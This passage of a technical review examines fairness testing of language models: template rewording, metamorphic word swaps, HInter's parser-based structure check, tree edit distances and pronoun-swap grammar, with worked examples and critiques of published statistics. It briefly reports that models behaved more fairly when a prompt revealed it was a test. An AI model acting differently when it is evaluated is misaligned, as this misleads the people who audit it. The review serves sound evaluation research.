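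Even if a tester avoids all these problems and both sentences of every pair match exactly, the result could still depend on which template the tester wrote. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) checked this in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* by rewording published templates and repeating the tests. They changed the tense, switched between active and passive, altered punctuation, used synonyms or added harmless phrases. They applied each rewording to both sentences of a pair, so the pairs still matched.

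One study used RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on four tasks. For sentiment, it reworded seven templates in 40 ways and tested whether the model rated sentences about men or women significantly more positively. The result changed for 13 of the 40 rewordings. In nine cases a significant advantage for men disappeared, in three one appeared, and in one it became an advantage for women.

The second task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. "A doctor bought a car" doesn't imply that a man bought a car, or that a woman did, so the right answer is always "neutral". The gap between female and male sentences in the share of neutral answers was −0.114 with the original template and 0.175 with the passive version ("A car was bought by a doctor"), so the bias changed direction.

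For toxicity, Seshadri and colleagues summed the gaps between each identity term's error rate and the overall rate. When they reworded the templates, this total fell by 25% for harmless texts the model labelled toxic and rose by 127% for toxic texts it missed.

The results changed most in the fourth task, where the model fills in a blank. The researchers measured whether it linked each character trait on a list more strongly with male words than with female ones, after correcting for how likely it was to predict those words regardless of the trait.

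| Template | Positive traits linked more with men | Negative traits linked more with men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| [person] is [trait]. | 21.7% | 21.1% |
| [person] was [trait]. | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| [person] can be described as [trait]. | 6.1% | 2.7% |

Even with perfectly matched pairs, a tester who wrote "is" in the template would conclude that the model links most traits with women, while a tester who wrote "was" would conclude the opposite.

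These results show that controlling for grammar within a pair doesn't ensure consistent results across templates. Let d(t) be the difference in the model's score when we swap the protected term in template t. Because both sentences in a pair have the same structure, a change in grammar didn't cause d(t), but d(t) may differ in size or even sign in another template. Adding more fillers doesn't solve this. The benchmark for the second task contains roughly two million examples, all from one template, so it measures d(t) very precisely for a single sentence pattern. To draw conclusions about the model in general, a tester needs many templates and should report how much d(t) varies between them as well as its average.

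Some of the variation may come from changes in meaning. Seshadri and colleagues concede that their rewordings need not be exact paraphrases, and one of them, "is prone to being", sounds more natural with faults than with virtues. But this doesn't justify relying on the original templates, since nobody had a special reason to choose "is" over "was".

### Rewording tests on current models

Another weakness of published templates is that newer models may have learned to behave well on them. A model tuned to a known template might look fair only in that exact wording. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that models used more gender-neutral pronouns when the prompt made it obvious that it was a test or was about gender.

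In November 2026, Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues, in *Seeing Is Locating*, studied bias about places in two closed models, GPT-6 Luna and Jev-1.14, which assign probabilities to a fixed list of answers. The models rated the average intelligence of residents at 500 locations, and the researchers compared the ratings with infant mortality, a stand-in for poverty. They used a rank correlation, in which −1 means that one ranking exactly reverses the other and 0 means no relation. They then repeated the test after rewording the introduction, paraphrasing the topic, using a scale from 1 to 5, or reversing the original scale.

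Jev's bias changed little with the wording of the prompt. When the prompt gave place names, the correlation was −0.90 in the original wording and between −0.83 and −0.89 in the others. Luna's correlation ranged from −0.62 to −0.31 in four of the five wordings and was close to zero (−0.01) on the reversed scale. Luna also gave nearly every place about the same rating, so even its clearer correlations reflect small differences.

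Rewording had a bigger effect on whether Luna answered. When the prompt gave coordinates, Luna refused 10% of the questions in the original wording and 61% on the reversed scale. The correlation covers only the places Luna rated, so rewording also changed which places were included. Neither model looked less biased in the published wording than in the others, which is evidence against tuning to the template. But these edits changed the instructions and the scale, not the grammar around the place name, so they don't repeat on newer models the experiment that Seshadri and colleagues ran.

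Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, separated the effect of wording from random variation. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether they agreed with 200 statements containing stereotypes. When asked with three equivalent wordings, the models changed their answers to 10.5% of the statements on average. When asked three times with the same wording, they still changed their answers to 6.3%, so more than half of the apparent sensitivity to wording was noise. Control edits address this problem more generally. Changing the wording mostly preserved the ranking of the models, but changing the format of the task reversed the order of 9 of the 28 pairs of models.

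Gan and colleagues also calculated how much more accurate an audit becomes when it spreads the same number of answers over more templates. They compared each audit's result with the model's bias score across 360 templates. An audit that took 200 answers from one template was off by 10.6 percentage points on average, while one that spread 200 answers at random over all the templates and statements was off by 1.9. The templates varied in task, assigned role and tone as well as wording, so sentence structure accounts for only part of the improvement.

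## Swapping words in real text and checking the parse

Real reviews, tweets and court judgments contain far more kinds of sentences than any set of templates, but a replacement that fits one sentence may not fit another. A tester who swaps words in real text therefore has to check each mutant before counting the model's answer to it.

### MT-NLP and its fluency filter

*Metamorphic Testing and Certified Mitigation of Fairness Violations in NLP Models* (Ma, Wang and Liu, 2020) presented an early tool of this kind, MT-NLP. The tool tags the words of a sentence and looks up every noun in ConceptNet, a network of everyday concepts joined by relations such as "is a". If a noun leads to "human" or a similar concept in at most two steps, the tool treats it as a person and changes it in one of two ways.

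The first way is to replace the noun by analogy. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, W, and words that people use in similar ways get similar lists. To change "actor" from male to female, the program calculates

W(new word) = W(actor) − W(male) + W(female)

and takes the word whose numbers are closest to the result, here "actress". Nobody has to write the pair into a word list, but nothing guarantees that the closest word has the same grammatical form as the old one.

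The second way is to insert an adjective, which turned "a gold train filled with Union soldiers" into "a gold train filled with Union male soldiers". The tool made 174,183 mutants from 20,000 samples of film reviews, 82% of them by insertion. A flip after an insertion may come from the extra wording rather than the gender it states, as in the triage audit that added a phrase.

Ma and colleagues found 2,874 flips across five sentiment systems, with flips in less than 1% of each system's tests. Some flips required only a tiny change in score. Google's service returned a number, and Ma and colleagues counted only a score of exactly zero as neutral, so a change from 0 to 0.001 was enough to change the label. Most of Google's flips were between neutral and another label.

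MT-NLP discards mutants that score badly on a standard measure of fluency, but it doesn't compare their grammar with the original's. Fluency scores can also miss obvious grammatical errors. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) examined Dutch swaps chosen by sentence likelihood, a measure of how probable a sentence is. Some had an adjective meaning "Turkish" where Dutch needs a noun. Others had the wrong adjective ending, a problem that English swaps don't have. These ungrammatical sentences were no less likely than the originals, though they should have been.

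A newer kind of filter checks meaning. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) uses a second model to estimate the probability that the original text implies the mutant and the probability that the mutant implies the original, then takes the lower one as the score. Checking both directions matters because a mutant that drops half the original may still follow from it. The method adds a fluency score because the second model tends to fail to detect bad grammar. This works for paraphrases but would reject most good counterfactual pairs, since sentences like "The man sold his car" and "The woman sold her car" don't imply each other.

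### HInter step by step

HInter, the tool by Souani and colleagues from the first section, compares parses instead. It works in four steps.

1. **Collect word pairs.** The pairs come automatically from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, about 150,000 social media posts that mention roughly a thousand demographic groups. Each pair belongs to one protected attribute, such as "man" and "woman" for gender.
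2. **Replace words.** If a text contains the first word of a pair, the program substitutes the second. To test two attributes together, it needs a word for each in the same text.
3. **Check the structure.** The program parses the original and the mutant and discards the mutant if the parses differ too much.
4. **Compare the answers.** The model under test gets both texts. If its answers differ, the program records a bias.

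Read literally, the second step replaces a word wherever it occurs, so "a black man in a black coat" would become "a white man in a white coat". The two parses would still match.

When HInter tests two attributes, it makes three mutants, one for each single swap and one with both. A text about a "black man" yields "white man", "black woman" and "white woman". This partly solves a problem with Lohia's multi-word swaps, which didn't show the tester which attribute had caused a flip. If only the double swap changes the answer, Souani and colleagues call it hidden intersectional bias, because single-attribute tests would miss it. HInter records hidden bias only if all three mutants pass the structure check. About one in six of the intersectional biases in their experiments were hidden.

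One of their examples is a review of *The Aristocats*, which the reviewer calls "so funny and cute" and says "not many people have seen". The first swap changes "people" to "non-masculine people", and the second changes "cute" to "manly". The model still labelled the review positive after either swap alone, but negative after both. This probably doesn't show bias against anyone. The second swap passes the structure check, but "manly" describes the film here, so the swap changes the reviewer's opinion rather than a person's protected attribute.

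### What exactly the structure check compares

The check first splits the original text and the mutant into sentences, and rejects the mutant if the numbers of sentences differ. Otherwise it parses each sentence and its counterpart, and lists the part-of-speech tags and, separately, the dependency labels of each in word order. If the tag lists or the label lists differ for any pair of sentences, it rejects the whole mutant.

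Each comparison allows as many errors as the lists differ in length. If the original has n labels and the mutant has n′, the mutant passes when

errors ≤ |n − n′|

To count errors, the program compares the two lists label by label. Whenever two labels differ, it counts one error. If it hasn't used up the allowance, it also skips one extra label in the longer list to realign the lists. When one list ends, it counts every label left in the other as an error.

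This description depends on how the lines of the published pseudocode are nested. It assumes the two lines that move both lists forward run on every pass through the loop. If they ran only after a mismatch, or only after the loop ended, the program would never move past the first pair of matching labels. It also assumes the extra skip stops once the allowance is used up, which agrees with Souani and colleagues' explanation.

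On this reading, a mutant fails only if the number of mismatches exceeds the difference in length between the lists, so the leftover labels never affect the result. Suppose the lists differ in length by three and the program finds two mismatches. It skips two extra labels and has one left over at the end, so mismatches and leftovers total three, which is within the allowance. With no mismatches, three labels are left over and the total is again three.

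### Three swaps by hand

The original in this invented example is "The British man sold his car."

| Word | Tag | Dependency label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The | DT | det |
| British | JJ | amod (adjective modifying a noun) |
| man | NN | nsubj |
| sold | VBD (past-tense verb) | root |
| his | PRP$ | nmod:poss |
| car | NN | obj (object) |
| . | . | punct |

The first swap replaces "British" with "Pakistani", a pair that Souani and colleagues also use. Both sentences have seven labels, so the check allows no errors. Like "British", "Pakistani" is an adjective modifying "man". Every tag and label matches, so the mutant passes.

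The second swap replaces "man" with "disabled man", the example Souani and colleagues give to justify the tolerance. The mutant, "The British disabled man sold his car.", has eight tags and the original has seven, so the check allows one error. The tags of "The" and "British" match. The program then compares "man" (NN) with "disabled" (JJ), counts one error, and skips an extra tag in the mutant, so it next compares "sold" with "sold". The remaining tags match, so the mutant passes the tag comparison with one error. The dependency comparison gives the same result, with its one mismatch between nsubj and amod.

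The third swap produces the object pronoun "him" where the sentence needs the possessive "his", the same mismatch as in Souani and colleagues' own rejected mutant. "The British man sold him car." has seven tags, so the check again allows no errors. The first four tags match, but the fifth is PRP instead of PRP$, so the check rejects the mutant without looking at the dependency labels.

| Mutant | Tags in each list | Errors allowed | Errors in the tags | Result |
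| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Pakistani man sold his car. | 7 and 7 | 0 | 0 | Passes |
| The British disabled man sold his car. | 7 and 8 | 1 | 1 | Passes |
| The British man sold him car. | 7 and 7 | 0 | 1 | Rejected |

### What the check cannot see

In the second swap, after the mismatch between "man" and "disabled", the program moves past "man" in both sentences without comparing the two, so it can miss an error there. Suppose the original is "The British man sells his car." and a faulty word pair turns "man" into "disabled men". The mutant, "The British disabled men sells his car.", is ungrammatical, but it passes if the parser labels the other words as before. If the pair turned "man" into just "men", the check would catch the error, because it would compare a singular noun (NN) with a plural one (NNS).

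Longer replacements make the check more lenient. Changing "He left." to "The man in the wheelchair left." increases the number of labels from three to seven, so the check allows four mismatches. The original has only three labels and can't produce more than three mismatches, so every seven-label sentence passes, including "Rain fell on the old town." This hardly matters for pairs like "man" and "woman" in long reviews, but it matters for short texts and for careful phrases about disability, such as "a person with a visual impairment".

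The check would also have accepted MT-NLP's "Union male soldiers", because it allows one error and the extra adjective counts as one. So a structure check of this kind doesn't remove the main weakness of insertions, which is that the original has no word to compare with the inserted one.

Another weakness is that the check compares lists of labels and ignores which word each link attaches to. In "The police stopped the man with a dog", the police may have used the dog to stop him, in which case "with a dog" modifies the verb. If "man" becomes "blind man", most readers will assume the dog is the man's guide dog, so "with a dog" modifies the noun instead.

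HInter can detect this with some dependency labeling schemes but not others. Universal Dependencies labels "dog" as obl when the phrase modifies a verb and nmod when it modifies a noun, so the lists differ. Some other schemes label "with" as prep and "dog" as pobj in both cases. The two lists then differ only by the inserted adjective, and the mutant passes even if the parser has correctly attached the phrase to a different word.

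The simplest repair is to compare heads as well as labels. For a swap of equal length, the tester can require that each word keeps its label and that its head stays in the same position. This stricter check depends more on the parser, and deciding what a "with" phrase modifies is one of the harder parsing tasks. Some valid mutants would then fail only because two equivalent sentences were parsed differently.

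### Other measures of structural distance

HInter's check gives a yes or no. Other methods measure the distance between two sentences, and the tester decides how much to accept.

String edit distance is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sentence into another. It is a poor guide to whether a swap keeps the sentence grammatical. Changing "his" to "him" takes one edit and makes the sentence ungrammatical, while changing "British" to "Pakistani" takes seven and leaves the grammar intact.

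*Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation* (He, Meister and Su, 2019) introduced relation-count distance, which counts how often each dependency label occurs in each sentence and adds up the absolute differences. The measure ignores word order. "On Friday, we went to the movies" and "We went to the movies on Friday" have the same relations apart from the comma, but they look very different when compared character by character. HInter's check would also reject that pair, because it compares the labels in order. A simple word swap doesn't move any words, so ignoring order there discards useful information and has no benefit.

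Tree edit distance compares parse trees directly. *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods* (2009) defines it as the sequence of operations, such as adding, replacing or removing a node, that turns one tree into the other with the lowest total weight. In the version used here, each node carries a dependency label and each operation has a weight of one. Removing a node attaches its dependents to its head, and adding a node can place it above existing neighbouring nodes.

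The table shows these measures for "The police stopped the man with a dog." and "The police stopped the blind man with a dog." In the first column of results, "with a dog" modifies the verb in both sentences. In the other two columns, it modifies the verb in the original and the noun in the mutant.

| Measure | Attachment unchanged | Attachment changes, labels prep and pobj | Attachment changes, Universal Dependencies labels |
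| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| String edit distance | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| HInter's check (1 error allowed) | 1 error, passes | 1 error, passes | 2 errors, rejected |
| Relation-count distance | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Tree edit distance | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Adding "blind" always gives a string distance of six, for its five letters and a space. The relation count is one, for the new adjective. Under Universal Dependencies, the count rises to three if the attachment also changes, because one `obl` disappears and one `nmod` appears. With the labels `prep` and `pobj`, the attachment change affects neither the relation count nor the result of HInter's check.

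Only the tree edit distance detects the new attachment under both schemes. One operation adds "blind". The shortest way to move "with a dog" under "man" is to delete the node for "man" and reinsert it above both its article and the "with" phrase, which brings the total to three operations. Universal Dependencies requires a fourth, to relabel obl as nmod.

HInter's tolerance would work better on these trees than on the lists. The two sentences differ by one word, so the tolerance would allow one operation. The pair would pass when the attachment stays the same, because the distance is one, and fail when it changes, because the distance is three or four. *XTE* (2020), a program that decides whether one text follows from another, uses a similar idea, dividing the tree edit distance by the difference in size between the two trees. That formula doesn't work for the most common swaps, because a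 one-word replacement leaves the trees the same size and the divisor is zero. Comparing the distance with the size difference, as HInter does with its lists, avoids the division.

Other ways of scaling the distance also have problems. *FastKASSIM* (2022), which measures how similar the grammar of two documents is, criticises an earlier tool for dividing the edit distance by the combined size of the trees minus two. Two ten-node trees with no labels in common need ten replacements, so their score is 10/18, or 0.56, although nothing in them matches. *FastKASSIM* switched to tree kernels, which score the overlap between trees, partly because computing many edit distances is slow on long documents. *Going Beyond Word Matching* (2024) turns each dependency tree into a polynomial and compares the terms, because this is easy to implement and fairly fast.

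Speed matters less for fairness tests, which compare one sentence with one near-copy. A graded score isn't much help either when the swap keeps the sentence the same length, because any distance above zero means that something besides the protected term has changed or that the parser has made a mistake.

### Structure-invariant testing: comparing the outputs

He et al. developed their distance to find errors in machine translation. The method assumes that two source sentences that differ by one word should have translations with the same structure. For example, Google Translate correctly translated "I live on campus with smart people" into Chinese, and also did so with "cute" in place of "smart". With "tall", the Chinese sentence meant "I live on campus, I am tall."

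The program finds such cases by hiding one noun or adjective at a time and using BERT, a language model from 2018, to suggest replacements. It keeps suggestions with the same part of speech, translates all the sentences, parses the translations and measures how far each parse is from that of the original sentence's translation. If the largest distance exceeds a threshold, the program reports the original sentence with the variants whose translations are farthest from its own.

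He and colleagues tried this on 200 sentences from CNN articles about politics and business and inspected every report by hand. The table gives the share of reports that contained a real translation error when the program showed only the farthest variant.

| What the program compared | Google Translate | Bing Microsoft Translator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Characters | 55.0% | 58.8% |
| Phrase types | 61.3% | 67.0% |
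| Dependency relations | 69.5% | 70.0% |

"Phrase types" refers to counts of each type of phrase in a different kind of parse, which divides a sentence into nested units such as noun phrases. Dependency relations did best, with 64 correct reports for Google and 70 for Bing. Raising the threshold made the reports more reliable. On Bing, raising it from 4 to 15 increased the share of correct reports from about 70% to 86% but produced fewer reports.

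The 70% figure is somewhat generous, because a report counted as correct if either the variant's translation or the original's contained an error. An error in the original's translation might have nothing to do with the structural difference that triggered the report. The comparison between rows is more informative because all three versions worked on the same translations. The gain of 11 to 15 percentage points over comparing characters is decent evidence that parses carry useful information about structure.

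The 70% figure does not measure the accuracy of a structure check in a fairness test. He and colleagues compare a system's outputs and look for differences in structure as signs of a fault, whereas HInter compares the inputs and discards a mutant whose structure differs, because the test is then invalid. A report from He and colleagues' method is correct if the translation is wrong, while a rejection by HInter is correct if the mutant isn't a fair counterpart of the original, which can't be determined by inspecting translations. Outputs also leave more room for harmless variation, since a sentence can have several good translations with different structures, such as He and colleagues' example of "10 years from now" and "after 10 years".

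Their other two sources of false reports also apply to fairness tests. The parser sometimes produces the wrong structure, and some replacements make no sense, as when BERT turned "on the way" into "on the fact".

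## What the experiments with parser checks show

Souani and colleagues tested HInter on 18 models and five collections of real documents: film reviews, contract clauses, EU laws, US Supreme Court opinions and case facts from the European Court of Human Rights. The swaps changed race, gender or "body", a category for appearance and disability.

Two of the models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, were chat models from around 2023 and did each task from a prompt with a few solved examples. The other 16 were classifiers made from four smaller and mostly older models, with a separate version for each legal collection. All are far behind current models, so the results are better evidence about the method than about AI today.

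When HInter changed two attributes at once and the altered text passed the structure check, the model's answer flipped in 14.61% of tests. The rate varied greatly between tasks.

| Documents | Possible answers | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | Four types of classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | positive or negative | 3.5% | 7.1% | not tested |
| Supreme Court opinions | one of 14 issue areas | 12.3% | 21.3% | 1.0% to 4.8% |
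| Contract clauses | one of 100 themes | 25.4% | 7.0% | 0% to 1.1% |
| Human rights cases | any of 10 articles, or none | 51.7% | 59.0% | 3.8% to 5.1% |
| EU laws | any of 100 subject labels | 89.6% | 91.0% | 19.0% to 23.0% |

The rates for EU laws are probably so high because each answer is a list of labels, and any difference between the two lists counts as a flip. If a model's decision about each label had an independent 2% chance of changing, the flip rate would be 2% on a yes-or-no task but about 87% with 100 labels (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

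The 14.61% also comes mostly from the EU laws collection. Each type of classifier flipped in about 14% to 16% of its tests overall, but in at most about 5% of its tests on any other collection. For the overall rates to be that high, EU laws must account for at least 60% of the classifiers' tests.

This makes the overall ranking of models misleading. Souani and colleagues report the lowest rate, 12.64%, for Llama 2, but on every legal collection its predictions flipped more often than those of all four types of classifier. Its average is low because it was also tested on film reviews, where flips were rare.

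### Hidden flips

Hidden flips, which appeared only when both attributes were swapped, made up 16.62% of the two-attribute flips. They don't prove that the two attributes interact, because two effects that simply add up can also produce a hidden flip. Suppose a review scores 0.54, the cutoff for "positive" is 0.5, and each swap lowers the score by 0.03. Either swap alone leaves the review positive at 0.51, but both together make it negative at 0.48.

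Single swaps changed the answer in 9.33% of tests. If every flip were random and independent with that probability, neither single swap would flip the answer in 82% (0.9067²) of the cases where the double swap did. The actual figure is 17%, so flips must cluster in the same texts. The model may be biased about those texts, or they may be borderline cases where almost any edit would change the answer. Control edits could distinguish these explanations, but HInter doesn't make any.

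Some of the chat models' flips may also be random. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* that software and hardware details can make answers vary even when a model is set to always pick the most probable next token.

### Mutants that pass the check but change the meaning

Like the swap from "cute" to "manly", some other mutants that Souani and colleagues present as revealing bias change more than a person's identity. One replaces "people" with "trans women". In an invented example, this swap turns "Most people dislike this law." into "Most trans women dislike this law." The mutant has one extra word, so the check allows one error. It finds exactly one, so the mutant passes. But the two sentences make different claims, and a classifier that labels only the second as being about minority rights is correct.

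Souani and colleagues inspected the list of word pairs by hand. This catches pairs that never make sense but misses pairs that make sense only in some sentences.

Swapping nationality words can change the correct subject label of an EU law. HInter's word pairs include "British" and "Pakistani", and the subject labels for EU laws include "Europe" and "Asia and Oceania". If a regulation on British beef becomes a regulation on Pakistani beef, the grammar is intact, but a good classifier *should* change its label, and HInter would record this as racial bias. Since EU laws supplied most of the classifiers' tests, such swaps could account for a noticeable part of the headline rate. The published results don't include a count of them.

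### The same tool on financial news

Hadj Kacem, Khanfir and Papadakis (2026), in *Towards a more efficient bias detection in financial language models*, used HInter to make 125,161 pairs from 16,969 passages of financial news. Five models labelled each passage as positive, negative or neutral. FinMA and FinGPT, both specialised versions of Llama 2, changed their label in about 3% to 6% of tests. The other three models, all small classifiers, did so in less than 1%. These rates are much closer to those for film reviews than to those for EU laws, which fits the idea that the number of possible answers strongly affects how often labels change.

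The study's word list treats "CEO" and "assistant" as a gender pair because the jobs are stereotypically male and female. But a CEO's resignation is more likely to be bad news for investors than an assistant's. The paper's example of a double swap turns "He leads the American firm to success." into "She leads the Asian firm to success." "American" describes the firm, so the second swap changes the company and still leaves the person's race unstated.

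Hadj Kacem and colleagues wanted to save money by using cheap models to choose tests for expensive ones. They ranked the pairs by how far each shifted a small classifier's probabilities. The top 20% of pairs exposed 73% of FinMA's flips, compared with about 20% for a random selection. They read this as a sign that models share biases. However, invalid pairs would produce the same pattern, because any competent model's output should change when a CEO becomes an assistant.

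They also report that the three small classifiers shared over 94% of the inputs that revealed bias. I'd be cautious about this figure because two of the classifiers have identical results, to two decimal places, in all nine columns of the results table. A mistake in the table or the experiment seems more likely than a coincidence.

Neither study shows how often current general-purpose models change their output on parser-checked pairs. Research on combined attributes has continued with other methods. For example, *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) evaluated six models with material from two existing benchmarks.

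### Does the check remove false alarms?

HInter's check discarded 97.58% of the mutants, about 129 million out of 132 million. Souani and colleagues conclude that simple word swaps mostly produce invalid tests. But long documents could produce such a high rate even if most of the changed sentences were fine, because a mutant is rejected if even one sentence fails. If a swap changed 35 sentences in a court judgment and each had an independent 90% chance of passing, the probability that all 35 passed would be 0.9³⁵, or 2.5%. Souani and colleagues also found that longer texts failed more often.

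The best evidence for the check comes from Grammarly's grammar scores for about 68,000 mutants of legal texts that the check kept and about 67,000 that it discarded.

| Mutants | Average score of the mutants | Average score of their originals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kept | 79.50 | 78.73 |
| Discarded | 73.40 | 78.44 |

So the check tends to remove mutants with worse grammar, but many of the discarded mutants may have been fine. If a quarter of them lost 20 points and the rest lost none, the average would fall by the same five points.

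Souani and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the check saves developers from inspecting about ten false alarms for every real error. To show this, they ran the 16 classifiers on the discarded mutants as well as the kept ones. The discarded mutants caused 7,604,247 flips, and the kept ones caused 779,224.

The experiments define a false alarm as a flip on a discarded mutant, but no person judged whether the discarded pairs were really invalid. By the same rule, every flip on a kept mutant counts as real, even if the swap changed the meaning. A check that discarded mutants at random would do even better on this measure. If it discarded 97.58% of them, we'd expect it to discard 97.58% of the flips too, which is about 40 "false alarms" for every "real" error.

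This comparison also suggests that discarded mutants flipped less often than kept ones, since they made up 97.58% of the mutants but only 90.71% of the flips. A kept mutant would be about four times as likely to flip as a discarded one, but this is a rough estimate because the two shares describe different tests. The first share includes film reviews and counts each mutant once, while the second covers only legal texts and counts the answers of several classifiers. Souani and colleagues also may not have run all 129 million discarded inputs, since they write of running "millions".

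Still, if broken grammar caused most flips, we'd expect discarded mutants to flip more often than kept ones. The discarded mutants may have been mostly long documents, in which a few changed words have less influence. Many of them may also have been good pairs, in which case the check discards real biases too. If just over one in ten of the flips on discarded mutants were real biases, the check would have lost more real biases than the total number of flips it kept.

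Losing valid pairs might seem harmless, since a program can always make more. It's harmless only if the check loses them evenly across groups.

### When the parser makes the mistake

A structure check can reject a valid mutant because the parser parsed it incorrectly. Names like "Will" and "Grace" are also ordinary words, so a parser may tag "Will" as a verb. It may also make more errors on names and group terms that were rare in its training data. If those terms are mostly associated with certain groups, the check will drop more of those groups' tests.

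The parser's errors matter most if the model under test has trouble with the same terms, which is plausible when both learned from similar text. In the following invented example, the check rejects all the pairs that the parser gets wrong. The model's prediction changes in 30% of those pairs and in 5% of the others.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid pairs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pairs the parser gets wrong | 20 | 200 |
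| Flips in those pairs | 6 | 60 |
| Flips in the other pairs | 49 | 40 |
| Flip rate without the check | 5.5% | 10% |
| Flip rate with the check | 5% | 5% |

The model changes its answer almost twice as often for group B, but after the check the two groups look the same.

Whether this happens in practice is unclear. The best-known evidence that parsers favour a group comes from Garimella, Banea and colleagues (2019), in *Women's Syntactic Resilience and Men's Grammatical Luck*. They sorted *Wall Street Journal* articles by the author's gender and trained parsers on text by women, by men or by both. Parsers trained only on men's writing did best on men's sentences, linking 83.21% of words to the right head with the right label, compared with 82.53% for parsers trained on both. On women's sentences, parsers trained on both did best, at 83.46%. Garimella and colleagues concluded that men had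 "lucked out", because the standard training data contains far more of their writing.

These differences are small, and the finding hasn't held up. Go and Falenska (2024), in *Is there Gender Bias in Dependency Parsing?*, repeated the experiments and got different results. The parser trained on women's writing did best on women's sentences, and the one trained on mixed data did best on men's. The original findings also didn't replicate consistently on German text or with a second type of parser.

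They also found a flaw in how the original study balanced its data. The study matched each woman's sentence with a man's sentence of similar length, and used less similar ones when close matches ran out. In the full English data, men's sentences were on average 0.24 tokens shorter than women's, but after balancing they were 3.19 tokens longer. Parsers make more mistakes in longer sentences, so the balancing alone made men's writing look harder to parse.

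Even if the original finding had held up, it would be about the gender of the author. A fairness test changes the people mentioned in a text but keeps the author the same.

In Hebrew, the masculine and feminine forms of a verb often look the same in writing because writers usually leave out the marks that distinguish them, so a parser has to guess the gender from context. *MRL Parsing Without Tears* (2024), which presents a Hebrew parser, warns, without measuring the effect, that the parser may guess by stereotype. If it does, a structure check that compared these gender labels might reject more pairs about female engineers than about male ones.

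None of this evidence concerns fairness tests directly. Testers could easily collect direct evidence by reporting how many mutants the check kept and discarded for each protected term. The number kept isn't enough by itself. For example, Hadj Kacem and colleagues tested 121,490 pairs involving race but only 22,972 involving body. Financial news may rarely mention people's bodies, or the check may reject more of these swaps, some of which add a word, as when "man" becomes "autistic man".

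### How to find out whether the check works

Human review can drastically change the results of an automated test. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) report an example from a different kind of test in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*. Automated classifiers flagged 312 cases in which Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 refused a harmful request but apparently complied with a mutated version, and human reviewers confirmed only 19 of them.

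A blind rating of kept and discarded pairs would be the decisive test of structure checks. A tester could draw 400 kept pairs and 400 discarded pairs at random and show them to people who don't know what the check decided or how the model answered. The raters would judge whether the mutant is grammatical and whether the two texts deserve the same answer. With samples of this size, the margin of error for the share of valid pairs in each group would be about five percentage points.

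Suppose the raters found that 80% of the kept flips came from valid pairs, but only 40% of the discarded ones did. Applied to the counts from Souani and colleagues, the check would have lowered the share of false alarms from 56% to 20%, but it would also have discarded 83% of the flips from valid pairs. If the raters instead found the same share of valid pairs in both samples, the check would have shrunk the test set without lowering the share of false alarms.

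The tester should also have people rate some pairs that didn't flip, with enough examples for each protected term. That would show whether the check rejects valid pairs about some groups more often than others.

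## Grammar: when one swap forces other changes

Replacing one word can require a different article, verb ending or pronoun elsewhere in the sentence. A mutant with only that one word changed is then faulty, although structure checks are based on the assumption that a good swap leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. English has few rules that force such changes, but they affect some of the most common swaps.

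### Pronouns with two counterparts

A program that turns "she" into "he" runs into trouble when it reaches "her", because English pronouns don't pair off neatly.

| Role | Feminine | Masculine | Neutral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | she | he | they |
| Object | her | him | them |
| Possessive before a noun | her | his | their |
| Possessive on its own | hers | his | theirs |

"Her" can become either "him" or "his", which is how a fixed word list produced "Him friends are kind" in the first section. Similarly, "his" becomes "her" in "His coat is blue" but "hers" in "That coat is his". Only the neutral column has a different form in every row, so the correct neutral pronoun is enough to identify the masculine and feminine ones, as *GATE X-E* (2024), a test set for gender-fair translation, points out.

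The simplest solution is to check the neighbouring words. The program in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* replaces "her" with "him" if the previous word is a verb like "gave" or the next word is one like "tomorrow", and with "his" otherwise. This correctly turns "I gave her the report, and her manager approved it" into "I gave him the report, and his manager approved it." But a rule based only on the preceding verb would also turn "She gave her books away" into "He gave him books away."

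*Matriarchy Classics* (Draelos, 2026) swaps the gendered words in whole novels by rule and uses a language model only where a pronoun has two possible counterparts. The program writes in both, as in "him/his coat is blue", and the model chooses one. The model can't change anything else. An automatic check found no pronoun errors in the 7,104 sentences of *Pride and Prejudice* and four in the 3,407 sentences of *The Great Gatsby*. However, the check confirms only that the model chose a permitted word, not that it chose the right one.

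### Articles and verbs

Changing "British" to "Indian" in "A British man called" gives "A Indian man called", so the article has to change too. *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias* (2024) solves this in its templates by giving the article its own slot, which a program can fill based on the next word. The right article depends on how that word sounds, so a program that checked only the first letter would wrongly write "an European man".

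Singular "they" takes the same verb form as plural "they". Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026), in *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, asked models whether sentences about what people deserve were fair. One was "She deserves a big raise because she brings in lots of clients." Replacing "she" with "they" also changes both verbs, giving "They deserve a big raise because they bring in lots of clients."

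HInter's structure check rejects the pair "his" and "him" for good reason, but it goes wrong on articles and verbs.

| Original | Mutant | Grammatical? | HInter's check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A British man called. | A Indian man called. | No | Passes |
| A British man called. | An Indian man called. | Yes | Passes |
| She deserves a raise. | They deserves a raise. | No | Passes |
| She deserves a raise. | They deserve a raise. | Yes | Rejected |

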